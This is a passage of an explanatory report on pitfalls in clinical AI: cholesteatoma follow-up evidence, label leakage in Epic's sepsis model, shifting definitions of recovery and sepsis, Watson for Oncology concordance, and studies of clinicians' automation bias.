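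Short follow-up alone can make it look as if about 90% of recurrences appear within five or six years. In *Mastoid Obliteration Using S53P4 Bioactive Glass in Cholesteatoma Surgery*, a study of 173 adults, 16 of 18 cases (89%) appeared within five years, but average follow-up was 53 months, so many patients had been followed for less than five years. *Cholesteatoma surgery in children* (2012) reports 22 of 25 recurrences (88%) within six years, but it covers operations from 1999 to 2009, which left almost no time for recurrences to appear more than ten years after surgery.

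Larger studies give a better idea of the risk. *Cholesteatoma Severity Determines the Risk of Recurrent Paediatric Cholesteatoma* (James, 2024) followed children treated in Toronto. *Pediatric Cholesteatoma Follow-Up* (Simon, Remangeon and colleagues, 2024) did the same in Paris. *Recurrence of Cholesteatoma* (Møller, Pedersen and colleagues, 2019) used records of nearly everyone who had cholesteatoma surgery on the Danish island of Funen over 33 years.

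| Study | Ears | Returned within 5 years | Later figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuo and colleagues | 73, children | 1.4% | 3.1% at 10 years, 11.6% at 15 |
| James | 408, children | 16.4% | 28.5% at 10 years |
| Simon and colleagues | 239, children | 16% | 21% at about 8 years |
| Møller and colleagues | 300, children | 37% | 44% of ears by the end of the study |
| Møller and colleagues | 760, adults | 15% | 21% of ears by the end of the study |

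In the Danish study, most recurrences were early, but at least 22 of the 133 in children and 48 of the 162 in adults came after five years.

The studies also count different kinds of disease. Residual disease grows from a remnant that the surgeon missed, while recurrent disease is a new growth that forms when the eardrum is drawn inwards again. James's figures and those from Paris in the table cover only recurrent disease, but the Danish and Taiwanese figures include both.

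The distinction matters because residual disease and new growths appear on different timetables. In Paris, residual disease had appeared in 39% of ears three years after the first operation, and the total levelled off at 45% after about six years. New growths continued to appear for more than eight years. Simon and colleagues therefore recommend MRI scans to find residual disease for at least five years after the last operation, and ear examinations for at least ten.

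*ESR Essentials*, a set of European recommendations on imaging, also advises at least five years of MRI. An AI system that shortened this to "five years of follow-up" would turn a minimum period for MRI into a limit on all follow-up tests.

### How much risk remains after five years?

Suppose cholesteatoma returns in 10% of ears within five years. What happens over fifteen years depends on the hazard, which is the rate at which the disease returns in ears that are still clear. If the hazard stays constant, 90% of the remaining ears stay clear in each five-year period:

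risk over 15 years = 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%

The total is much lower if the hazard falls.

| Hazard after the first five years | Risk over 15 years | Share of these cases found by year 5 | Remaining risk for an ear clear at year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 27.1% | 37% | 19% |
| Halves in each five-year period | 16.8% | 59% | 7.6% |
| Drops to a tenth and stays there | 11.9% | 84% | 2.1% |

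All three rows are consistent with the same five-year study. Only longer observation can tell them apart.

The Toronto results are close to the first row. A constant hazard would turn 16.4% at five years into 30.1% at ten, and James found 28.5%, although only 22 ears were still under observation by then. Massoud, Farhat and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term recurrence of cholesteatoma after surgery*, pooled 84 studies and found recurrence rates of 7% at one year, 18% at five and 39% at fifteen. These rates are weaker evidence of a lasting risk than they seem, because they come from studies with different lengths of follow-up, not from one group of patients over time, and more than 90% of the studies were of low quality. Handoko, Handoko and Wahyudi (2026), in *Evaluating long-term recurrence of cholesteatoma following primary surgery*, report the same rise from 7% to 39%, but they take it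 from Massoud and colleagues, so they don't independently confirm it.

Long-term figures can also be too high. The usual method assumes that patients who stop attending have the same risk as those who continue. If people with healthy ears are more likely to stop, the patients who remain will have a higher risk than the group as a whole.

The last column of the table matters most for a surgeon deciding whether to discharge a child. In Toronto, an ear that was clear at five years had about a 14% chance of a recurrence in the next five (12.1 ÷ 83.6). At one visit a year, that is roughly 35 visits for each recurrence found. The risk varied a lot with the extent of the original disease. Ears with a small, confined cholesteatoma had no recurrences after 3.3 years, while those with the more severe stage 3 disease had about an 18% chance of one between years five and ten.

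Five years of follow-up therefore seems too short for a child who had an extensive cholesteatoma, but could be reasonable after a small one. None of these studies compared children discharged at five years with children followed for longer, so the benefit of the extra visits is uncertain. Telling families to come back if they notice a problem is not a safe substitute for scheduled visits. Kuo points out that cholesteatoma can cause no symptoms for years, and that hearing can stay stable because the growth conducts sound in place of the bones it has destroyed.

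### The Epic sepsis model

For sepsis, the relevant period is hours. Epic, whose software holds patient records for many American hospitals, supplied a model that repeatedly updates each inpatient's risk of sepsis. The company reported c statistics of 0.76 to 0.83.

Researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the model in 2021. Lobentanzer (2026) reports in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* that, across 38,455 hospital stays, the model had a c statistic of 0.63 and missed 67% of sepsis cases at a threshold hospitals used for alerts. It sent alerts on about 18% of patients. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, only 12% of the patients it flagged went on to have sepsis. In 1,000 stays, the model would flag about 180 patients, of whom about 22 would have sepsis,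 and it would miss about 44 others who had sepsis.

Part of the gap came from the label. Epic had trained the model to predict sepsis at the time clinicians recognized it, whereas the Michigan team used a definition closer to Medicare's. A model trained on clinicians' recognition of sepsis can learn to predict what they suspect instead of the disease, as with the test orders in the children's sepsis label.

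Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested this possibility in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* by leaving out predictions that came too late to be useful. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) and Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* report some of the results below.

| Predictions included | c statistic |
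|---|---|
| The whole hospital stay | 0.87 |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Before a clinician ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |
| Before clinicians recognized sepsis | 0.47 |

Once the team removed the predictions that followed clinical recognition, the model did no better than chance.

An invented case shows how the higher scores can arise. At 10:00 a doctor suspects sepsis, orders a blood culture and starts antibiotics. At 10:30 the model receives this information and its risk score jumps. At 14:00 the patient's test results meet the formal criteria for sepsis. A study that compares 10:30 with 14:00 credits the model with three and a half hours of warning, although the doctor suspected sepsis half an hour before the score rose.

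Researchers call this label leakage, because the inputs contain traces of the answer. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* discusses the common method of judging each patient by the highest score of the whole stay. This method makes the leakage worse, since the highest score may come after treatment has started.

The drop to 0.47 may overstate the problem a little. The signs of sepsis are weakest before anyone suspects it, so any model would do worse in those hours. The study also covered only one health system, and an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organizations had published evidence that the model benefited patients when they used it in different workflows.

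But *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a similar lack of warning across 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Texas. Within a six-hour window, the model detected 14.7% of sepsis cases, and its median warning time was zero minutes.

### What has happened to the model since?

All of these results concern version 1, which used the same fixed formula at every hospital. Epic released version 2 in November 2022. It uses a different type of model and a newer definition of sepsis, and each hospital trains it on its own patients' data. An Epic spokesperson told Vaidya, a health technology reporter, that this local training is meant to address differences between hospitals.

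Version 2 ranks patients better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2026, covers 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems and reports c statistics from 0.82 to 0.92. There were still many alerts, and most were false alarms. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, also from 2026, Dutta, McMurry and Tasi found moderate performance and some warning before onset, but how much warning depended on how they defined sepsis.

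A model can warn before onset but after a doctor already suspects the condition. Version 2 still uses medicines given and procedures performed as inputs, so label leakage remains possible even if the c statistic is high. A hospital considering the model should ask how well it performs before the first blood culture or antibiotic.

A correct prediction can still come too late if its time horizon is tied to the wrong event. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts based on eight real sepsis cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the onset time that many models use as their label. An alert two hours before this onset would therefore reach them five hours after they wanted to act. Clinicians may suspect sepsis sooner when reading a case than when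 working on a busy ward, so the real gap could be smaller.

The model's history also shows how evidence about AI goes out of date. *Safeguarding Clinical Reasoning*, published three years after version 2, cites the 67% and 18% figures as its warning about the Epic model without saying that they apply to version 1. The warning about local testing is still sound, but the figures don't describe what a hospital would install today.

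### When the benefit comes too late for the patient

Some treatments cause harm immediately and help only after years. The delay is called time to benefit, and it can make standard advice wrong for someone who is unlikely to live that long. Bowel cancer screening, for example, takes around a decade to prevent many deaths, but a colonoscopy can cause bleeding the same day.

Suppose strict blood sugar control causes 4 dangerous episodes of low blood sugar per 1,000 patients each year. Suppose it also prevents 10 cases of serious eye damage per 1,000 patients each year, but only from the third year on.

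| Time on treatment | Harms caused per 1,000 | Cases of eye damage prevented per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 8 | 0 |
| 3 years and 4 months | about 13 | about 13 |
| 10 years | 40 | 80 |

If the two outcomes count equally, treatment makes sense for someone who will probably live another ten years, but not for someone who will probably live two. A ten-year trial would show a clear benefit, and a system that used only the trial's conclusion could recommend the treatment to both patients.

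Risk scores can cause a similar error, because many estimate the chance of an event as if the patient could not die of anything else first. For example, a woman with advanced cancer might have an even chance of dying from it within two years and a score that puts her ten-year risk of a heart attack at 30%. If both risks stay constant over time, her actual ten-year risk of a heart attack is only about 9%, because she will probably die of cancer before one happens. The benefit she can expect from a preventive drug shrinks accordingly.

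Some guidelines already relax their targets for people with a short life expectancy. To apply this exception, a system needs an estimate of the patient's life expectancy, which doctors often don't write down. The estimate is also uncertain, since half of patients with a median survival of two years live longer. And a patient may accept an early risk for a small chance of a later benefit, or refuse a treatment that would probably work soon enough to benefit her.

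Tests that reward agreement with guidelines may miss this kind of mistake. In Bergamaschi and colleagues' benchmark, a model that sensibly left out a slow-acting treatment could lose points unless both the case and the scoring criteria accounted for life expectancy.

### Advice from superseded guidelines

A language model is trained on text written up to a certain date, so it can't draw on a later guideline unless someone supplies it. Even a guideline published shortly before that date may have little influence, because the training data will contain years of articles, lecture notes and exam questions repeating the old advice and perhaps only a few months of text about the new.

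In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested how well LLMs know and use clinical guidelines. They extracted 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines published between 2015 and August 2025 and turned each into a conversation. Eight models had to recognize the recommendation, name the guideline it came from and, in a separate task, give advice that followed it.

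| Task | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Recognize the recommendation | 71.1% | 89.6% |
| Name the guideline | 3.6% | 29.7% |
| Give advice that follows it | 21.8% | 63.2% |

The models came out between April 2024 and August 2025, and current ones may well do better. A language model did the scoring, but its judgments agreed substantially with clinicians' judgments.

The low scores for naming the guideline matter most when advice is outdated, because a clinician who doesn't know which guideline a recommendation comes from can't check whether a newer one has replaced it. The scores for following guidelines are harder to interpret, because Tan and colleagues treated everything from 2015 onwards as up to date, and some recommendations from 2016 have surely changed since. A model that gave the newer advice could be marked wrong.

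Letting a system look up documents helps only if the documents are current. Outdated guidelines lowered the models' scores in Bergamaschi and colleagues' benchmark, and OpenEvidence relied on a 2018 guideline in Kaul and Khurshid's cholesterol case. A hospital that adds new guidelines to the system's collection without removing the old ones may get answers based on either.

Fifteen-year results can only come from operations done at least fifteen years ago, so newer evidence isn't always better. Kuo and colleagues' study of late cholesteatoma includes children who had surgery as early as 1982. Møller and colleagues found that recurrence in children became less common over the decades they studied, so the long-term risk after a modern operation may be lower than the older figures indicate. A surgeon planning follow-up today has to combine recent five-year results with late results from older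 operations. If an AI system gives a single figure for fifteen-year risk, it should include the dates of the operations the figure is based on.

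## What do its clinical terms mean?

The studies of cholesteatoma surgery count different kinds of disease as "recurrence", so each figure can be correct under its own study's definition. A term's operational definition is the measurable criterion that decides whether the term applies to a patient. If an AI system leaves out this definition, it can tell the clinician something true but misleading.

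### Ten patients and four recovery rates

A hearing threshold is the quietest sound a person can detect, so a lower number means better hearing. Suppose ten patients finish treatment for sudden hearing loss with thresholds of 18, 24, 25, 28, 29, 30, 34, 42, 55 and 70 decibels (dB) in the affected ear.

| What counts as "recovery" | Patients who recovered | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 dB or better | 1 | 10% |
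| 25 dB or better | 3 | 30% |
| 30 dB or better | 6 | 60% |
| 45 dB or better | 8 | 80% |

Researchers use all four cut-offs. *Safeguarding Clinical Reasoning* uses 25 dB as the cut-off for a return to normal hearing and 30 dB for "serviceable" hearing. *Short-term effects of intravenous batroxobin in treatment of sudden sensorineural hearing loss* grades the same patients by two sets of criteria. In the Chinese set, a complete recovery requires 20 dB or a match with the other ear.

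The 45 dB cut-off comes from an AI model. *Predicting Sudden Sensorineural Hearing Loss Recovery with Patient-Personalized Seigel's Criteria* counts patients as recovered if they reach 25 dB, or if they reach 45 dB after improving by more than 15 dB. If all ten patients improved by more than 15 dB, the recovery rate under this definition would be 80%. A doctor who took "recovery" to mean normal hearing would expect eight of the ten patients to have it, when only three would.

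The term "serviceable" is no clearer. *Intratympanic steroid administration and predictors of recovery in sudden sensorineural hearing loss* follows an American guideline that sets the limit at 50 dB and also requires the patient to recognize at least half of the words in a test. By that definition, up to eight of the ten patients have serviceable hearing, compared with six if the limit is 30 dB.

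The jump from 30% to 60% comes entirely from the patients at 28, 29 and 30 dB, who hear almost as well as the patient at 25 dB. A measured threshold can easily differ by 5 dB on a repeat test, so some of them might change groups even if their hearing hasn't changed. The median (29.5 dB) or the ten individual results would be more informative than either rate.

### Five definitions, the same 127 patients

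*Comparison of hearing recovery criteria in sudden sensorineural hearing loss* (Inoue, Bogaz and colleagues, 2015) applied five published criteria to 127 patients at a Brazilian university hospital.

| What counts as a significant recovery | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| Hearing improves by at least 10 dB | 70.1% |
| Hearing improves by more than 20% of the possible gain | 64.6% |
| Hearing improves by at least 30 dB, or reaches 20 dB or the level of the other ear | 38.6% |
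| Hearing improves by more than 50%, or comes within 10 dB of the other ear | 34.6% |
| Hearing moves to a better category and ends as normal or mild loss | 27.6% |

If a patient has one normal ear and her other ear improves from 110 dB to 70 dB, she has recovered according to the first three rows but not the last two. With the improved ear alone, she still couldn't follow an ordinary conversation without a hearing aid.

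Changing one definition can greatly change the recovery rate. The last criterion originally counted any move to a better category as recovery, which would have given a rate of 51.2%. Inoue and colleagues thought that a patient left with moderate hearing loss hadn't recovered in any useful sense, so they tightened the criterion, and the rate fell to 27.6%. They consider this strict version the closest to what clinicians expect. Their judgment is reasonable, but someone who had been completely deaf in one ear might value a smaller gain.

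Inoue and colleagues also cite a review that found 40 methods of analysis in 52 controlled trials of treatments for this condition. An AI system that pooled their "recovery rates" would be averaging different things. Even with a shared definition, the rates wouldn't be fully comparable, because patients start with different degrees of loss. By the strictest criterion, half of the patients with moderate loss recovered but only 11.5% of those with profound loss.

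### Better at what?

"Better" has no measurable meaning until someone chooses an outcome. In Kuo's example of two throat cancer operations with comparable survival, laser surgery through the mouth preserved the larynx in more patients than open surgery did (92% versus 71%). Kuo adds that the laser patients typically left hospital after 12 days instead of 22, and needed a feeding tube for 7 days instead of 16. A system designed only to free hospital beds would therefore also recommend laser surgery, but because of the shorter stay.

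The evidence for these differences is fairly weak. Kuo and two co-authors looked back at 53 patients who had surgery between 1990 and 2008, 25 with the laser and 28 with open surgery. The study was not randomized. Surgeons tend to use the laser for tumours that are small and easy to reach, and open surgery became less common after 2000, so the laser patients may have had tumours that were easier to treat or more modern care. The percentages are also based on small numbers, about two lost larynxes in one group and eight in the other.

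"Comparable" here means that the study did not establish a difference in survival, which is much weaker than showing that survival was the same. Three-year survival was 79% after laser surgery and 64% after open surgery, a gap that could be due to chance. But the groups were so small that, by a rough calculation, the true difference could be anywhere from 9 percentage points in favour of open surgery to 39 in favour of the laser.

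Most of the outcomes here favour the laser, so it hardly matters which outcome a system chooses, but the choice does matter when outcomes conflict. Suppose that after operation A, 80 of 100 patients are alive at five years and 60% of the survivors still have their larynx. After operation B, 74 of 100 are alive and 90% of them still have it. Six more patients survive with A, but only 48 are alive with their larynx, compared with about 67 after B. A bigger trial would make these numbers more precise, but which operation is better would still depend on how much extra risk of death the patient would accept to keep her voice.

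### What counted as agreement with Watson for Oncology

IBM sold Watson for Oncology to hospitals in the 2010s. The software sorted cancer treatments into "Recommended", "For consideration" and "Not recommended". IBM trained it on the preferences of doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. Researchers elsewhere measured how often its advice matched that of their own doctors, so they had to decide whether a treatment listed "For consideration" counted as a match.

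IBM's *A Trusted Treatment Option from Watson* reported 96% agreement for lung cancer at a hospital in Bangalore. *Assessing Concordance With Watson for Oncology, a Cognitive Computing Decision Support System* (Lee, Ahn and colleagues, 2018) compared Watson's advice with the treatment that 656 colon cancer patients had received at a hospital in Incheon, South Korea. Watson "Recommended" that treatment in 48.9% of cases, and agreement rose to 65.8% under a looser standard of "acceptable". *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer* (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2019) found 46.4% agreement among 69 patients at the same hospital, or 87.0% if "For consideration" counted as agreement.

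Lobentanzer contrasts the 96% with the 48.9% as an example of later evidence falling short of expectations. This is partly unfair because the figures are for different cancers in different countries. IBM itself reported only 81% for colon cancer at the Bangalore hospital, and agreement on lung cancer was also high elsewhere, from 87% to 97% in the Thai and Chinese studies that *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* lists. But the definition of agreement probably explains part of the gap. According to The ASCO Post's *How Watson for Oncology Is Advancing Personalized Patient Care*, the Bangalore hospital's breast cancer study counted both categories as agreement, and its lung cancer study may have done the same.

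A loose definition can also hide differences between systems. *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence* gives results for two versions of another tool, Lung Cancer Assistant. The version that applied guideline rules exactly matched the recorded treatment in 57% of cases, and the version that estimated probabilities in 27%. Including partial matches raised the figures to 79% and 76%.

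Even a strict agreement rate doesn't show who was right. In Kim and colleagues' study, the doctors' choices fitted the main American guideline 97.1% of the time and Watson's 88.4%, yet the doctors and Watson agreed in fewer than half the cases, because the guideline often allows several treatments. Lee and colleagues found agreement of only 20.2% for patients aged 70 or over, compared with 63.8% for younger ones. In some cases Watson may have been more cautious than the doctors, rather than overtreating frail people, since Kim and colleagues report that it advised against oxaliplatin, a drug that can damage nerves, in patients over 70. Cost also mattered, because Korean insurance didn't cover every drug that Watson suggested.

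### Who has sepsis?

Sepsis has several official definitions, written for different purposes. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* applies three of them to the same 198,494 hospital visits in and around Massachusetts.

| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research and model development | 2.9% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% |
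| SEP-1 | Quality reporting by US hospitals | 1.2% |

All three definitions are based on signs of infection and organ dysfunction, but they differ in what counts as evidence. The Adult Sepsis Event, for instance, requires several days of antibiotics, which excludes patients whose doctors suspected an infection but soon changed their minds. The c statistic of Epic's sepsis model ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition. A hospital that trained the model on Sepsis-3 but judged it against the hospital's SEP-1 reports would count many alerts as false even though the patients met the Sepsis-3 definition.

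Researchers can also interpret the same definition differently. Sepsis-3 doesn't specify exactly when sepsis begins, so some studies use the first organ dysfunction, some use the first suspicion of infection, and others use whichever came earlier. Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, applied all three to records from one American hospital's intensive care units. The number of sepsis cases ranged from 867 to 2,178, mainly because the team excluded patients whose sepsis began within four hours of arrival, and earlier onset times led to more exclusions.

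The choice of onset time changed the c statistic by up to 0.06, about as much as the choice between three types of model. The best model on the hardest definition scored 0.829, below the worst model on the easiest one (0.844). Much of the difference between definitions disappeared when Cohen and colleagues applied the strictest exclusions to all of them, so a developer could improve a model's apparent performance by leaving out patients who are hard to predict.

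### Labels from billing codes

Many developers take their labels from the diagnosis codes that hospitals record at discharge, often for billing. These codes miss most sepsis. Mellhammar, Wollter and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Sepsis Incidence Using Administrative Data and Clinical Medical Record Review*, had reviewers read a sample of records from a region of Sweden and estimated that 4.1% of hospital patients had sepsis in 2019. Using only codes that name sepsis, the estimate was 1.0%, and those codes caught only about a quarter of the cases the reviewers found.

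Of 1,000 patients, then, about 41 would have sepsis, and the codes would identify about 10 of them. A model trained on the codes would learn to classify the other 31 as not having sepsis, and a validation study that used the same codes wouldn't reveal the error.

The patients with codes also tend to be sicker. *Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance* reports that, in German hospitals, 41.9% of patients with a code for severe sepsis died in hospital, compared with 27.8% of those whom reviewers identified from the charts. A model that learned from such codes might miss many of the milder cases.

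Payment rules can distort codes further. Kuo describes doctors who avoided the code for metabolic syndrome, a cluster of conditions that includes obesity and high blood pressure, because it could lead an insurer to refuse payment. They recorded high blood pressure instead. A model trained on such records would underestimate how many patients had the syndrome. Kuo doesn't say how common this was, and his example uses a coding system that American hospitals have since replaced.

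### When a code changes meaning

Hospitals often have to translate codes before they can use a system built elsewhere, and the translation can lose information. China's version of the international disease codes has up to ten digits, while the World Health Organization's has four. *National incidence and mortality of hospitalized sepsis in China* gives the example of O08.200×006, which stands for a septic embolism after an abortion or an ectopic or molar pregnancy. Its four-digit parent, O08.2, covers embolism after any of these without mentioning infection. Software that shortened the code would drop the sepsis from the patient's record, and software that translated every O08.2 as sepsis would wrongly label some patients as septic.

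The inputs need translating too. When the Massachusetts hospitals set up Epic's model, they matched each input to a local equivalent and took a blank oxygen field to mean that the patient was breathing ordinary air. This is usually right, because nurses are less likely to fill in the field when a patient isn't getting oxygen. But if a nurse starts oxygen and doesn't record it, the model will treat a good blood oxygen reading as a sign of healthy lungs. The software will run normally either way, so nobody is likely to notice the error unless they compare some translated records with the originals.

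### What a claim of improvement has to state

*Safeguarding Clinical Reasoning* singles out "improvement", "safety", "risk reduction", "significant" and "necessary" as words that need special care. Before a clinician acts on a claim that a treatment improves something, the claim should state four things:

- **Comparator:** Improved compared with what? Inoue and colleagues cite studies in which 32 to 65% of patients with sudden hearing loss got better without treatment, so "60% improved" may describe a useless drug.
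- **Measure:** Is it the hearing threshold, word recognition or the patient's own opinion?
- **Size of change:** A 10 dB gain can restore normal hearing in one patient and make little difference to another.
- **Time point:** Hearing at discharge may differ from hearing a year later.

"The treatment improves hearing" might then become "three months after treatment, 60% of treated patients and 45% of untreated patients could hear at 30 dB or better". A doctor reading the second version can see the 30 dB threshold and decide whether she agrees with it.

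"Safe" needs the same details, along with the harms researchers looked for and the number of patients they followed. If none of 100 patients had a serious complication, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

"Significant" can mean important, or it can mean that chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference. Whether a result is statistically significant can also depend on how the outcome is defined. *Metabolic syndrome and idiopathic sudden sensori-neural hearing loss* compares 15 patients who had metabolic syndrome with 24 who didn't. Complete recovery was less common with the syndrome (33% versus 58%), but the difference was not statistically significant. When partial recovery also counted, the rates were 60% and 92%, and the difference was significant. An AI summary could accurately report either result alone, and its reader would not know about the other.

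This much precision isn't always necessary. A leaflet can say that most people's hearing improves without giving a cut-off. Precision is also unnecessary when every reasonable definition leads to the same decision. A patient with a serious infection and collapsing blood pressure needs urgent treatment whichever definition of sepsis the hospital uses. For the patient whose hearing threshold was 28 dB after treatment, the label matters if it determines whether she gets more treatment. In that case, her doctor should also ask how well she can follow a conversation.

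## Can clinicians spot a wrong premise?

A doctor who asks a patient how well she follows conversations learns something a hearing test doesn't show. In a study published in 2010, Saul Weiner's team measured how often doctors working without AI ask questions like this. The team sent actors posing as patients to 111 internists at 14 American practices, without telling the doctors which patients were actors.

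Each actor gave two hints, one about a possible medical complication and one about a possible problem in the patient's life. The actors' answers to doctors' questions about the hints varied from visit to visit, and sometimes neither hint turned out to indicate a problem.

| What lay behind the hints | Visits that ended in an error-free plan |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73% |
| A medical complication | 38% |
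| A difficulty in the patient's life | 22% |
| Both | 9% |

Doctors asked about 63% of the medical hints and 51% of the hints about the patient's life. The study used only four scenarios, and every visit included a deliberate opportunity for error, so these figures don't measure how often doctors make mistakes in ordinary practice.

Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues describe two of the cases in *Integrating Contextual Factors into Clinical Decision Support to Reduce Contextual Error*. In one, a man with worsening asthma mentions that things have been tough since he lost his job. If the doctor asks, he explains that he is using less of an expensive inhaler to make it last. He needs a cheaper inhaler, and a higher dose would be a contextual error. About 80% of the doctors asked, but only 30% of the visits ended with a plan that dealt with the cost. So at least half of the doctors asked about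 his situation but didn't adapt the plan to it.

In the other case, a 73-year-old man has lost weight for no obvious reason and gives four clues that he is homeless and short of food. Doctors who missed the clues typically ordered a CT scan, a colonoscopy and a chest X-ray to look for cancer. An AI system that knew only his age and weight loss would probably recommend much the same tests, which would be reasonable for a man who had enough to eat.

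Doctors generally know what to do about such problems. The team had first tested the cases on paper and revised them until board-certified physicians who were told about the patient's circumstances seldom made a mistake. In the clinic, doctors had to notice the problem themselves and then remember it when they wrote the plan.

The team also had 601 real patients carry hidden audio recorders into their appointments. In 35% of the visits, good care depended on a circumstance in the patient's life, and doctors failed to address it in 41% of those. So about 14% of all visits (0.41 × 35%) ended in a contextual error. Over the next nine months, the original problem improved in 46% of patients whose plan contained such an error and in 71% of the others.

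Training helped less than the first tests suggested. After a series of workshops, medical residents did better than untrained residents when they saw actors they knew were testing them, but not when they saw real patients. Regular feedback on recorded visits changed practice a little. In a programme with 666 clinicians, it raised the share of relevant circumstances addressed in care plans from 67% to 72%.

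### Putting the patient's circumstances on the screen

If doctors overlook circumstances because they are busy, software could remind them. In a 2022 trial covering 452 visits to 39 clinicians, Weiner and colleagues asked patients at two Chicago medical centres to fill in a short questionnaire before their appointment. One question was whether they had trouble taking their medicines as instructed. The software combined the answers with warning signs from the record, such as missed appointments. In a randomly chosen group of visits, it displayed the result in the clinician's note and sometimes added an alert.

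| | Without the display | With the display |
|---|---|---|
| Warning signs the clinician asked about | 50.2% | 59.4% |
| Relevant circumstances the care plan addressed | 50.1% | 57.7% |
| Problems that had improved about six months later | 48.5% | 42.6% |

The first two differences were statistically significant, but the display did not improve outcomes. The lower figure in the last row could be due to chance.

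The trial was too small to show whether the display helps patients. The display raised the share of circumstances that plans addressed by about 8 percentage points. If addressing them raises the chance of improvement from 46% to 71%, as the recorded visits suggest, the display would raise the overall rate of improvement by only about 2 points (0.08 × 25). The trial tracked about 900 problems, too few to reliably detect such a small change. Some clinics also can't do much about what they learn, for example when a patient needs transport and the clinic has none to offer.

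Clinicians responded much more to what patients said than to what they wrote. The odds that a clinician asked about a problem were 85% lower if the patient had ticked it on the questionnaire than if the patient mentioned it aloud. Circumstances that clinicians uncovered by asking were also far more likely to reach the care plan, although clinicians who ask may be the ones who are inclined to act. Clinicians could likewise overlook a line such as "assumes the patient uses her drops daily" printed under a system's advice.

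### Planted errors in AI advice

Automation bias is a second problem, because a clinician may accept a machine's advice even when the evidence against it is plainly visible. A randomized trial tested this with 44 physicians in Pakistan. It was published in *NEJM AI* in April 2026, and earlier as the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All the physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically.

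The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six. The trial's registration, as reproduced by Veeva, describes these errors as subtle but recognizable to a trained doctor. About 70% of each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

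| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the gap in the reasoning score was 14 points. If the whole gap came from the three altered cases, the physicians scored about 28 points lower on those cases.

Ashoo (2026), a physician who writes about medical AI, gives the second row of figures as the trial's accuracy result in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, which explains why accounts of the trial differ. Ashoo also reports that AI training made no difference. Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether training makes a difference, only that 20 hours of it is not enough protection.

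Junior clinicians did worse still in a September 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine*. Ashoo reports that they detected 15.8% of the hallucinations, or invented statements, in medical information from GPT-4o during simulated consultations. Thirteen percent found none, and the clinicians were no better at finding errors when more was at stake for the patient.

Experienced doctors may be better at resisting bad advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology answered 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing an AI system's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The AI's answer led them to correct 110 wrong answers and to abandon 23 right ones. When a physician was right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer about 65% of the time.

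### Is an unstated premise harder to see?

The errors in these studies were wrong statements or answers that a knowledgeable reader could recognize from the text. A false premise can be harder to notice because every sentence of the advice may be true.

Spotting a wrong premise can also be easier, because the clinician may know the patient. A doctor who remembers that the woman with glaucoma stopped using her drops in March doesn't need to find an error in the text. Weiner's results with written cases suggest that doctors do well once they know the relevant fact, but his results with actors posing as patients suggest that they often don't find it out.

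Spotting a wrong premise depends heavily on having the relevant fact available, as an incident in another trial shows. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, doctors worked through written cases with a customized version of GPT-4. The system told one doctor that a patient had a fever. When the doctor objected that the case didn't mention one, the system corrected itself, saying that 99.6 °F was not technically a fever. The doctor could correct the error because the written case included the temperature.

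Written cases can't show whether a doctor would uncover a missing fact, because there is no patient to ask. None of the AI trials described here gave doctors advice that fit the written record but was wrong because of something the patient would have revealed if asked. Sending Weiner's actors to doctors who use an AI system would directly test whether the doctors uncover such facts.

The nearest evidence comes from *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), which tested whether doctors would give up a false premise when the results contradicted it. In the first experiment, 105 doctors treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI system had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less so. The labels were meaningless, since in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. After each decision,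 the doctor saw whether the patient recovered.

The doctors gave the drug more often to the patients labelled highly sensitive and generally kept trusting the labels despite the results. In a second experiment, the drug had no effect on any patient, and the doctors did not notice that either.

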